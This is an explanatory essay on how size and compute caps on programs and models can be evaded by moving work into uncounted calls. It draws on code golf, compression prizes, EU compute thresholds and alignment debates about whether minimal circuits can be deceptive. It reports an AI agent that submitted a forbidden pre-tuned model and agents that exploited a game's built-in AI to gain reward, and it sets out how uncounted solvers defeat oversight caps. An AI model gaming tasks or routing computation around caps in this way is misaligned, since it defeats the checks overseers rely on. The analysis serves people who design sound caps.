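# Hiding computation in uncounted subroutines when model or program size is capped

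## What caps and exempt calls are

People who build or oversee computer systems often limit how large a program or model may be, or how much computation it may use. The limit seldom covers everything the program relies on. A program may call a standard library, look up a record in a database or query another model, and the rules commonly don't count the code or computation behind those calls. Work can then move to the uncounted parts, so the counted figure stays low while the whole system does as much work as before, or more. Organisers of programming contests, designers of machine-learning benchmarks and drafters of AI regulation have all had to deal with this problem.

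### A program that forwards the question

Suppose a program may be at most 1,000 bytes long and must answer 10,000 hard yes-or-no questions. A list of the answers, at one bit per question, takes 1,250 bytes, which is over the limit even without the code to read it. A self-contained program therefore has to use a rule or method of calculation that exploits some regularity in the answers and takes less space than the list. Presumably that is the purpose of the limit.

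Now let the program query a larger model without charge, through a function called `ask`. In the programming language Python the whole program can be:

`print(ask(input()))`

This 19-byte program reads a question, passes it to the larger model and prints the reply. If the larger model answers correctly, the program passes with 981 bytes to spare. If that model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, it fills 16 gigabytes, and the count covers about a billionth of the material that produces the answers. Harder questions would need a better model behind `ask`, but the program would stay the same length. It would also fit within a 100-byte limit. An uncounted database that holds the answers could replace the model.

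A program could also do part of the work itself and forward the rest to an exempt call. But code that does any of the work adds bytes, so the winner of a contest for the shortest program forwards everything. Under a plain limit of 1,000 bytes, mixed programs also qualify, and which program people or algorithms find depends on how they search.

This trick is familiar in code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. On Codidact's *Default Rules* page, members of the question-and-answer site vote on which loopholes to ban, and the entry with the most votes is "outsourcing the answer". Its example is a program that should print the Fibonacci numbers but instead queries an online service and prints the response. Lower entries describe other places to put material that the byte count excludes, such as the file name, macros defined outside the submitted code, and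 the specification of the platform the program must run on.

### The terms

A *cap* limits or penalizes the size, running time, memory or compute of a program or model. The *capped artifact* is the program or model the cap applies to, which in the example is the 19 bytes of Python. An *exempt call* uses an outside component, and the cap omits or undercounts the resources this takes. The *accounting boundary* separates what the cap counts from what it leaves out. *Offloading* means moving work the cap was meant to limit into exempt calls, whether intentionally or not.

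In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, an idealised version of the exempt call is a query to an *oracle*, a component that answers a fixed type of question and whose inner work the analysis ignores. Each answer counts as one step for the calling machine, even if no algorithm can answer the question. Leaving a database or a commercial model out of a cap amounts to treating it as an oracle, though it isn't one in this strict sense, because somebody pays for its electricity. In some alignment proposals, a small model similarly makes uncounted reads of a much larger model's internal state.

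Defining what counts toward a size cap can take many rules. The Hutter Prize pays for better compression of one fixed file, a billion bytes of Wikipedia text. Its rules add the length of the compressor to the length of the self-extracting archive, so an entrant gains nothing by moving data from one to the other. The programs must run without input from files, the network or dictionaries. Entrants may use standard libraries for purposes such as reading and writing files, and the length of any command-line options counts toward the total. The rules also include a general ban on decompressors that secretly receive "outside" information, which suggests that the organisers did not expect the specific rules to cover every way such information could get in.

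The line between counted and exempt work is harder to draw for AI agents, which are models that work through a task by calling software tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools* (2026), a study of agents that handle images as well as text, counts the tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) in a model's reasoning and in its tool requests. It leaves out what the tools send back because the execution environment produces it. A count that also left out the requests could miss most of what a model writes. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma model without a separate reasoning stage spent between 87.8 and 98.2 per cent of its output tokens on tool calls, depending on the workload. Neither way of counting includes the work the tools do in response.

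### The quantities under the cap

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an object down in a fixed language. For a program, file size is a fair approximation. Fixing the language matters because the forwarding program is short only in a language that already contains `ask`.

Parameter count is the usual measure of a neural network's size. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a billion of them, at two bytes each, take up two gigabytes.

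Running time is the number of steps a program takes, or the seconds it needs on a given machine. Since seconds depend on the machine, the Hutter Prize sets its time limit by dividing 70,000 hours by the machine's score on a standard speed test. The limit is about 49 hours on one core of its test laptop. Memory is the storage a program occupies while it runs. Even a few lines of code can fill any amount of memory, so the prize separately caps working memory at 10 gigabytes and disk at 100 gigabytes.

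A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. It is the usual unit for the compute that goes into training or running a model. For many language models, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) on the EU's AI Act give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The law uses such figures as thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks. Nothing forbids a developer to cross the line, but crossing it brings duties, so the threshold is a cap of the penalty kind.

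A model can be smaller than another on one of these quantities and larger on a different one. One worked example in the Commission's guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap on parameters would favour the second model, while a cap on training compute would favour the first. Capping one quantity therefore leaves the others free to grow, even without exempt calls.

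### Why designers leave calls out

One reason to exempt a component is that the designer already trusts it. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for papers for a contest in training language models on little text, limits the submitted model to 100 million words of training text. Entrants may use other models in training and fine-tune them without restriction, but must choose them from the organisers' list. Text that these models generate still counts towards the limit.

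In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend that regulators leave out the cost of open models and datasets that a developer obtains for free from others. Because anyone can download these, they see them as a "zero-effort floor" beneath any new project. A regulator wants to know how far the project rises above that floor.

Shared libraries are also hard to count. If a thousand programs use the same 50-megabyte library, adding the full 50 megabytes to each program's size counts the library a thousand times. Adding a thousandth of it to each makes a program's size depend on how many other programs use the library. Neither figure is very informative about the program itself, and the simplest way to avoid choosing between them is to leave the library out.

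Other compute is impractical to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that records of how open models and datasets were made are patchy, and the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. The European Commission gives a similar reason for not counting the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data (text or images that a model generated), which "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". Compute used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access does count, including compute for samples the developer discarded.

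Some exemptions are meant to protect an activity, such as safety testing. If safety testing counted toward a threshold, a developer near the limit would have a reason to skimp on it. Casper and colleagues and the Commission would both leave it out of the count.

These reasons are sound, but nearly all of them concern the component, not how the capped artifact uses it. An overseer may have every reason to trust a database and still learn nothing from the size of a program that gets all its answers there. An exemption can also change what people do. Casper and colleagues describe a developer who openly releases a half-finished model, then builds on it and counts only the second half of the work. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators still count resources the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

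### Offloading needs no intent

Suppose a search lists every possible program in order of length, runs each on the 10,000 questions and stops at the first that passes. (No computer could finish such a search, but that does not affect the argument.) If `ask` is available and the model behind it answers correctly, the search stops at 19 bytes or earlier, before reaching the long programs that work out the answers themselves. It favors the forwarding program because that program has the shortest counted length, and no intent to evade the cap is involved. The same holds for a human contestant, an evolutionary algorithm or the training of a neural network, provided that the uncounted route is among the options and the search can reach it.

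Searches do find such routes in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts from researchers whose systems surprised them. In one, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards rose and training seemed to go well, but when the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently. The researchers had to change the environment so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

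In another case, from 2002, which involved no software agent, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that should oscillate at 25 kilohertz, and withheld the capacitors that an engineer would normally use for timing. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that scored almost perfectly. It used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Neither experiment had a cap on size or compute, only an assumption about which part of the system would do the work. The collection shows that this happens even in searches with nothing resembling a motive, but it cannot show how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising.

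Language models complicate the question of intent because they write down reasons. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to turn a raw language model into a useful one. Developers' own pipelines for this step take thousands of processor-hours. One agent, Kimi K2.5, failed several times and then submitted a model that its developer had already tuned, which the rules forbade. The agent acknowledged the substitution in a comment in its script. The designer of a cap doesn't have to decide whether this amounts to intent, because the ten-hour limit would have missed the same much larger amount of compute if the agent had picked up the wrong file by mistake.

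*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general result behind these cases. It models a world with L features that a person values and an optimizer whose objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so more of one feature means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise its score by trading a little of that feature for a little more of one in the objective, so the state would not be final.

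To apply this to a cap, take two features, economy in counted resources and economy in uncounted resources, and an objective that includes only the first. The second then falls to its minimum, so uncounted use grows to whatever ceiling exists. This result assumes that more uncounted use can always reduce counted use, which may stop being true with real caps. Once the program is down to 19 bytes, putting a still larger model behind `ask` saves nothing, so the pressure stops, but by then the program does none of the work itself. Including every feature doesn't necessarily make an objective safe either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the same framework with an agent whose objective includes all the features people care about, and still finds conditions under which optimization can end in catastrophe. For caps, this suggests that counting every call may not be enough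 if the calls are weighted wrongly.

### Harmless reuse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the end state in their theorem need not be bad, and the same is often true of exempt calls. A program that calls a calculator to multiply two numbers has moved work to where the cap doesn't count it, but this is usually fine. An examiner can allow calculators when testing whether students can set up an equation, but not when testing mental arithmetic.

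A logic solver is a less trivial case. In *PrologMCP* (2026), a language model translates a logic problem into Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction, and a solver draws the conclusions. As the problems grew deeper, average token use per question rose from 1,075 to 1,303 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the solver, and from 1,296 to 1,835 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasoned without one. If a token cap is meant to limit spending, using the solver makes sense because it costs very little to run. If the cap is meant to test how much deduction the model can do within a fixed budget, the solver does the deduction being tested, and the token count covers only the translation.

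Even the forwarding program is harmless under some caps. If the cap exists because a cheap sensor with a permanent network connection has only 1,000 bytes of storage, 19 bytes of Python are an excellent solution, and the size of the model at the other end does not matter. If the cap exists so that an inspector can read the program and see how it reaches its answers, the same 19 bytes defeat that purpose, because the inspector would still have to work out how the 16-gigabyte model produces them.

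## Saying what the cap is meant to guarantee

When a cap is set by a sensor's storage, the program only has to fit. Most caps, like the inspector's, treat small size as evidence of another property that is harder to measure. That property might even be honesty, when a small model has to report what a larger one knows. A call to an uncounted subroutine can make this inference fail without changing the measured size, so a designer should write the inference down before deciding what counts toward the cap.

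"Small" needs a definition too. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about whether AI systems might scheme against their developers, finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". One meaning he examines, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Researchers who study circuits count logic gates instead. The two measures can give opposite answers about whether a small program is likely to contain an optimizer.

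### Generalization, inspection and danger

A small program that does well on many questions has probably found a rule that also works on new ones. A counting argument makes this precise. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ programs of 100 bytes or less, and a program that errs on more than 5.5 per cent of questions has a chance of less than 0.945¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting 10,000 randomly drawn questions all right. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of at least one program this small and this inaccurate getting them all right is far below 1 per cent. At 1,000 bytes, the same calculation only rules out error rates above about 43 per cent, which is not much use for yes-or-no questions, where guessing has an error rate of 50 per cent.

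The calculation also covers the forwarding program. Adding `ask` to the language does not change the number of short programs, so the inference holds as long as the model behind `ask` is fixed before anyone draws the questions. It fails if someone can fill an uncounted database after seeing the questions.

A person inspecting a program can read a short one more quickly than a long one, but may still find it hard to follow. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which tests claims that small subnetworks explain what a language model does, treats minimality as only one criterion, alongside how far the subnetwork preserves the model's behaviour and how localised that behaviour is. If a program makes exempt calls, the inspector also has to know what each call will return. This is easy for a documented sorting function, but a call to a large model may leave most of the program's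 behaviour unexplained.

Inferring that a small model is not dangerous assumes that a smaller model can do less, and so do less harm. Legal compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy in roughly this way. An exempt call breaks the inference if it supplies the ability the small model lacks, which a calculator usually doesn't. Leaving out openly available models makes sense if the cap is meant to show how much danger a developer adds to the world, as with the "zero-effort floor" of Casper and colleagues. But if the cap is meant to show how dangerous the finished system is, those models should count too.

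### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

People also hope that a small enough program has no room for a hidden optimizer. In his 2018 post *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated this hope in a form that others could challenge. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search may find what Christiano calls a daemon, a goal-directed process that predicts well only because doing so serves its goals. Perhaps it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, its predictions may serve those goals at the user's expense.

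Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight, however long they take to run. He blamed "too much compute", and suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid the problem. So he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops. Each gate runs once per input, so the number of gates limits both how much the circuit can store and how much it can compute.

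Christiano argues informally that minimal circuits are daemon-free. A daemon has to use gates to work out whether it should currently predict well. A circuit that skips this reasoning and goes "straight to the answer 'yes'" makes the same predictions with fewer gates, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit. The smaller circuit also can never decide to predict badly. In his second version of the intuition, the daemon does real work to solve the problem, so the part that does this work must be a smaller circuit inside it.

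He saw two difficulties. Nobody had a good definition of "daemon" or "optimization", and the parts of a circuit may be so entangled that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated. A smaller circuit may still exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without giving an efficient way to build it.

The argument is about the smallest circuit, but a designer who sets a cap accepts any circuit within it. If 600 gates are enough for a task and the cap allows 1,000, a daemon could use the other 400 for its extra reasoning.

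The choice of measure may also affect whether training produces a learned optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself performs optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) hypothesizes that penalizing description length favours such models and penalizing running time disfavours them. Its example is a task with a single long maze. Writing out every turn takes many bits, whereas a general search procedure for mazes is short, so pressure for short code may produce a program that can solve any maze. A time penalty instead favours doing the search during training and storing the result. A cap on code length can therefore support the inference that a program will generalize while making a learned optimizer more likely. The paper also offers a conjecture close to Christiano's, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a learned optimizer, but calls it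 speculative.

### Replies to the question

Readers of Christiano's post soon proposed counterexamples. One was human evolution, which had too little compute to produce people who reason their way from "maximize inclusive fitness" to good behaviour. It gave them subgoals instead, such as eating tasty food and making friends. A minimal circuit might save gates in the same way and keep pursuing the subgoals where they no longer help. Christiano accepted the point as important. He came to distinguish "upstream" daemons, which pursue things that usually lead to success, from "downstream" ones, which pursue success as a means to some further end. He said his argument could plausibly apply only to the downstream kind.

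Another reply describes a circuit that must predict what a person would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to a maximum k. The obvious design chains k copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that reads the nth result. A circuit that always reads the last result needs no selector, so it is smaller. It passes if the person never uses the extra steps to change an answer on inputs that could appear in training. On other inputs, the simulated person has had more time to think than the designer intended and may use it to change the answer.

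A third case is predicting an opponent in a series of games. The predictor may have to contain a model of the opponent, who can play one way during training and another way later. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* limits the conjecture to tasks "that do not require deception to solve", which might exclude some cases of this kind.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger replied in a separate post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which changed Christiano's mind. Christiano later called it "a reasonably convincing negative answer". Hubinger defines a model's behaviour as deceptive if the model generalizes in a way that produces a malign failure, whatever goes on inside it. He represents each task as a set of states, the actions available in them, the rules for moving between states and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. His construction has five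 steps.

1. Take a set of tasks and a required average score B. Let L be the smallest circuit that averages at least B over the set. Assume that L works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it faces and then running that policy.
2. Assume that for one task in the set, T_bad, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merge the tasks into one large task, T\*. Each run starts in one of the original tasks, chosen with equal probability, and stays there. Actions and rewards remain as they were.
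4. A circuit's expected score on T\* now equals its average score over the original set. "At least B on T\*" and "at least B on average over the set" are the same condition, so the smallest circuit that meets it is L in both cases.
5. Some runs of T\* start in T_bad, where L runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the single task T\* therefore behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The formal part shows only that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can misbehave, then so can a minimal circuit for a single task. As a commenter pointed out, the proof uses no property of deception, so any other property could take its place. It also doesn't use the assumption that L searches. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, and replied that he included the detail about search to make the assumptions plausible.

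So the case rests on the first two steps. Why would the smallest circuit search at all, when it could store a good policy for each task? Hubinger answers that a table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm has a fixed size, so with enough tasks the learner is smaller. The commenter who raised this objection was thinking of the fastest program, for which a huge table may be ideal, whereas a minimal circuit has to pay for every entry. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has a toy model that points the same way. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N different situations, and producing an algorithm that supplies x bits of its own in each situation costs f(x). Each situation then receives

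(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, training can tune the policy less for each situation, and x matters more. The model is about training, not minimal circuits, and the paper itself says that it makes questionable simplifying assumptions.

The assumption that the search finds a deceptive policy is harder to support. Hubinger argues that selecting the smallest or fastest search L does not necessarily make L look for small or fast policies, a problem he calls "forwarding the guarantee". This makes a bad policy possible, but the post does not give an example of one. Hubinger also says that L is in a sense trying its best to solve the task, and that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems. Christiano thought the counterexample should not scare people away from penalizing compute. If the people who evaluate a model understand why economical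 search is safer, they could reward the model for searching that way internally, though he found it "totally unclear" whether this would work when repeated.

Hubinger's later post, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, describes another weakness in the speed argument, which assumes that a deceptive model must work out each time what its training rewards. A model with memory can store the result and look it up, so the penalty shrinks to the computation needed for the lookup. If the cap also exempts memory reads, the penalty disappears.

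### Adding a free solver

All of these arguments assume that the circuit's size includes all the computation it uses to reason. The derivation below covers the case where it doesn't, and is original rather than a published result. It uses a magic box called Opt, which takes a program for scoring n-bit strings and returns the string with the highest score. Each use of Opt counts as only n evaluations of that program, although trying every string would take 2ⁿ. Opt comes from another of Christiano's posts, *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, where he used it as a rough model of machine learning.

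Suppose Opt is a gate in the circuit, and the cap counts one gate for the call and one for each bit of the goal (the scoring program). This count leaves out the wires for the circuit's own input and output, which every version needs. With a 500-bit goal and 100-bit answers, the total is 501. An ordinary circuit of that size performs at most 501 gate operations per input, but this one can trigger a search through 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings. Longer answers would enlarge the search without lengthening the goal. The gate count is therefore almost useless as a measure of how much optimization takes place.

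Christiano's shortcut to "yes" also no longer makes the circuit smaller. A daemon has a goal other than accurate prediction, but predicts accurately for now because doing so serves that goal. Its reasoning about when to predict well happens inside the solver, so deleting that reasoning removes no counted gates. The daemon and a circuit whose goal is accurate prediction therefore differ in size only by the lengths of their goals. If the goal of predicting accurately takes 500 bits and the daemon's takes 300, the daemon is smaller, at 301 gates against 501.

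This comparison understates the daemon's size, because the solver can work out that accurate prediction is advantageous only if the scoring program describes enough of the daemon's situation. If that description takes another 400 bits, the daemon needs 701 gates and the honest circuit is once again smaller. But an uncounted database of facts about the world could supply the description, so two exemptions that look harmless separately may be worse together.

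The second version of Christiano's argument fails for a simpler reason. It depends on finding the useful work as a smaller circuit inside the daemon, but when the solver isn't counted, that work happens outside the counted circuit. What remains inside is mostly a goal and a call to the solver. The gate cap has in effect become a cap on description length that doesn't limit compute, and Christiano already expected daemons under those conditions.

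Hubinger's merging of tasks still works, because it applies to any measure of size. His assumption that the circuit searches becomes much easier to satisfy when the solver is uncounted. Suppose a table of stored policies takes 100 gates per task and a self-contained learner takes a million. The learner is smaller than the table only above 10,000 tasks. With an uncounted solver and a 500-bit goal, searching is smaller from the sixth task onwards. The assumption about deception still needs separate support. The goal could include a preference for small policies, but that would add gates, so the smallest circuit doesn't include it unless it is needed to reach the required score. A commenter on *Aligning a toy model of optimization* raised the related worry that a program returned by Opt may itself contain an optimizer.

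An uncounted solver may still help with oversight. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests building optimization into a system by hand, so that the learned part supplies only the objective and has less need to develop its own optimizer. The optimizer is then in a known place, and an overseer can record every objective that crosses the accounting boundary. But the assurance would have to come from reading those objectives, and a 500-bit scoring program may be hard to understand.

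A narrower exempt call weakens the cap's guarantee much less. If a call can only sort a list and never takes more than K operations, then a circuit with s ordinary gates and q such calls performs at most s + qK operations. The limit is looser than before, but the designer can calculate by how much, and the call cannot contain a goal. The table applies the same test to each of the four inferences.

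| "It is small, so it ..." | Exempt call that breaks the inference | Exempt call that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| generalizes | A database that someone can fill after seeing the test questions | A library or model fixed before anyone draws the questions |
| can be inspected | A large model whose replies the inspector can neither predict nor check | A documented function whose results the inspector can check |
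| has no room for a hidden optimizer | A solver or model that accepts arbitrary goals | A fixed operation with a known maximum cost |
| is not dangerous | A tool that supplies a harmful ability the program lacks | A tool that adds no harmful ability, such as a calculator in most settings |

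## Capping description length when the language and libraries are free

The effect of any cap on description length depends on the language, as in the example of the forwarding program and `ask`. Algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs, shows how much the choice of language can matter.

### Shortest programs and two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on it.

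Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. If y is today's Wikipedia and x is tomorrow's, K(x|y) is roughly the size of one day's edits, however large Wikipedia is.

Real data mix regularity with noise, so the minimum description length principle splits a description into two parts. For a model M and data D, it looks for the model with the smallest total

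L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write the model down and L(D|M) the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. If the model gives the data probability P(D|M), the data take about log₂(1/P(D|M)) bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. The frequently asked questions in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* describe two useless extremes. A model that stores the whole dataset predicts it with certainty, which makes L(D|M) zero but L(M) as long as the data. A model that treats all strings as equally likely is tiny, but the data then take up their full length.

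The two parts need equal weight. According to the same page, halving the charge for the model makes the model that stores everything the winner. To see why, let m be the length of the model and d the length of the encoded data. Together they describe D, so m + d can't be less than K(D), apart from a small constant. The discounted total is

m/2 + d = (m + d)/2 + d/2

and this is smallest when d is zero, with everything inside the model. Any other discount has the same effect if the dataset is large enough and the search is good enough. An exempt component therefore doesn't have to be free to attract all the work. It only has to cost less per bit than the alternative.

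### What the invariance constant can hold

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change K(x). For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages that can express every computable procedure, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter. Any program in V becomes a program in U once it has a V interpreter, written in U, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most that length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

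Theorists can often ignore c because it doesn't grow with x, but a designer who caps the length of a finite program can't. The theorem sets no upper limit on c, so the interpreter may contain any finite amount of material, including the answers.

Suppose D is a dataset of a billion random bits, U is an ordinary language, and V is a language built from them. If a program starts with 1, V runs the rest of it as a U program. If it starts with 0, V reads seven more bits, ignores them and prints D. V is universal, and every U program works in it with one extra bit. But D has an 8-bit program in V and needs about a billion bits in U. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant c of about a billion bits, because any V interpreter written in U has to contain D.

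A billion bits is 125 megabytes. The record entry in Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, from September 2024, reproduces a billion bytes of Wikipedia text from a total of 110,793,128 bytes. A language with that entry built in could print the whole text from an 8-bit program, and its constant would be smaller than V's. No judge would accept a language described that way, but a Python installation that happens to include a large language model as a package is the same kind of language.

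### What an exempt oracle leaves under the cap

When a program can read a fixed database y without charge, the cap applies to K(x|y) instead of K(x). A self-contained program for x could include y and then run the program that reads it, so

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + c

where c covers the code that joins the two. A capped program of n bits can therefore help to print an object whose complexity is as high as n + K(y), give or take a constant. The cap bounds only n, the part that the program adds to the database. This is a sensible quantity to limit if the designer wants to know what is new in the program, but it says nothing about how much the whole system contains.

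With free queries to an oracle, the measure becomes K(x|oracle), the length of the shortest program that prints x using those queries. If ordinary code can answer the oracle's queries, the inequality above still applies, with that code as y. If the oracle is a 16-gigabyte model, K(y) could be as high as 128 billion bits. No code can replace an idealised oracle that answers uncomputable questions, so the inequality gives no limit in that case.

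There is also a bound that holds for any oracle. If a program receives b bits of answers while printing x, a self-contained program can store those bits and replay them. So K(x) is at most K(x|oracle) + b, plus a small overhead for keeping track of the answers, and each yes-or-no reply contributes at most about one bit. The forwarding program receives 10,000 such replies, one for each question, which together make up the 1,250-byte answer table that didn't fit under the 1,000-byte cap. The bound limits how much information the oracle supplies but not how much computation it does, because a single bit can be the result of a very long computation and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

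### How compression contests count the decompressor

Compression contests have had to turn these inequalities into rules. The Hutter Prize explains that it counts the decompressor's size because entrants could otherwise submit a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains the original file and prints it from an empty archive. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a ranking with similar rules, adds the size of a zip file of the decompressor to that of the compressed text. This adds little to the total for entrants who don't cheat, since typical decompressors are under 100 kilobytes and the original text is a gigabyte.

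The compressor's length counts because an entrant could otherwise do the long search beforehand and submit a "compressor" that ignores its input and prints the finished archive. A decompressor submitted as a separate file normally counts twice, which removes an advantage from putting the compressed text inside the decompressor and submitting an empty compressor. The organisers also refuse to supply a database of background knowledge without counting its length. They argue that Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a short algorithm to extract such a database from it.

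An older challenge shows that even a small gap in what is counted can be exploited. In *Coding challenge goes wrong*, Toohey (2025) describes how Mike Goldman offered $5,000 in 2001 to anyone who could compress a randomly generated file. Less than 0.4 per cent of files can shrink by even one byte, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But Goldman agreed that Patrick Craig could submit several compressed files instead of one. Craig asked for a 3-megabyte file, split it into 219 pieces and left out the same byte at each split. A program restores the original by joining the pieces and putting the byte back at every join.

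With 218 joins, this saves about 218 bytes, and Craig wins if the decompressor is shorter than that. Goldman refused to pay. The missing information is in the positions of the joins, which the file system records as the lengths of the pieces. Choosing 218 positions out of three million takes about 3,300 bits (410 bytes), nearly twice the saving. In *Compression of random binary data*, Jollans (2017) quotes a fellow mailing-list member who also pointed out that the files and the file-system information together were larger than the original.

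Requiring everything to be in one file closes this gap, because that file must then record where each piece ends. The Calgary Compression Challenge works this way. Its programs may take input only from other files in the same archive, and the score is the archive's size.

### Code golf with free decompression

Disputes also arise over software that unpacks a program. Hutter Prize entrants had used the packer UPX to shrink an executable from about 400 to 150 kilobytes, and Mullen (2024), in *Are executable packers against the spirit of the contest?*, asked whether this was a forbidden "additional installation". An executable packed with UPX carries its own unpacking code, so the byte count already includes that code. By contrast, a Python program can decompress data by calling the `zlib` library, without containing the decompression code itself.

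Free library code hardly matters for the Hutter Prize, where a few dozen kilobytes are negligible next to a 110-megabyte total. But in a contest between 200-byte programs, such as the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, the library is much longer than the entries. Entrants wrote Python programs for 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which a program turns one coloured grid into another. A correct program scored 2,500 points minus its length in bytes, with a minimum of one. The organisers wrote in NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* that they hoped concise programs "emphasizing robustness and simplicity" could become reference solutions for the puzzles.

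Strong teams used the free libraries to shorten their entries. Shibata (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, says entries could use `zlib` and two other standard compressors. An entrant compresses the program, stores the result as data, and adds a short wrapper that unpacks and runs it. Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER (2025), in *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*, say their fourth-place team asked a language model for repetitive, consistently named code that would compress well, even if it was longer before compression. The 19th-place team of Mao (2025), in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, also tried `zlib`. Shibata's team also renamed variables so that their letters would take fewer bits, and used an evolutionary search to tune the compressed data. Across about 50 tasks, this saved some 700 bytes compared with ordinary `zlib`.

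The ranking was fair because the decompressor contains no answers to the puzzles and everyone could use it. But the contest measured length in a language that includes `zlib`, and the shortest program in that language may be harder to read than a longer one, which is a problem if the organisers want reference solutions.

An entry from the second-place team is further from the organisers' aim, though its answers are inside the counted bytes. In task 48, a program must decide whether a path of cyan cells connects two red blocks, and the server checked programs on 270 fixed cases. *fun with magic hashes in python*, by lydxn, describes a program that answers without looking for a path. It feeds the grid and a string of seed characters to Python's built-in `hash` function, which scrambles its input into a number, and reads the answer from one bit of that number. A random seed gets all 270 answers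 right with probability 2⁻²⁷⁰, so the seed has to carry about 270 bits, or 39 characters at seven bits each. lydxn sorted the cases into 39 groups with a second, simpler calculation, then searched for the seed one character at a time. The search took less than an hour, and the 92-byte program is shorter than any real path-finder the entrants found.

On a new grid this program can only guess. The counting argument for generalization doesn't rule this out, because there are up to 2⁷³⁶ programs of 92 bytes and only 2²⁷⁰ possible sets of answers. The free `hash` function let the program store the answers in fewer bytes, but it didn't contain them. More test cases would fix the problem. With 10,000 evenly balanced cases, the seed alone would need more than 1,250 bytes, and a program that finds the path would be much shorter.

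### Counting the size of a neural network

For neural networks, the designer has to decide how many bits to count for each parameter. The number of parameters is a poor measure of description length because a single parameter can have any number of digits. The Hutter Prize's organisers point out that all of enwik9, the contest's text file, fits into the digits of one real number. BIC, a standard statistical penalty that increases with each parameter, would count that model as about 15 bits. A cap in bytes avoids this because extra digits take up more bytes. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest uses a 16 MB cap.

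Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how much difference the model's own size makes. They turned language models into compressors through arithmetic coding, a method that gives likely symbols short codes. They then calculated the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with and without the model's parameters at two bytes each. On enwik9 they obtained these figures:

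| Compressor | Model not counted | Model counted |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |

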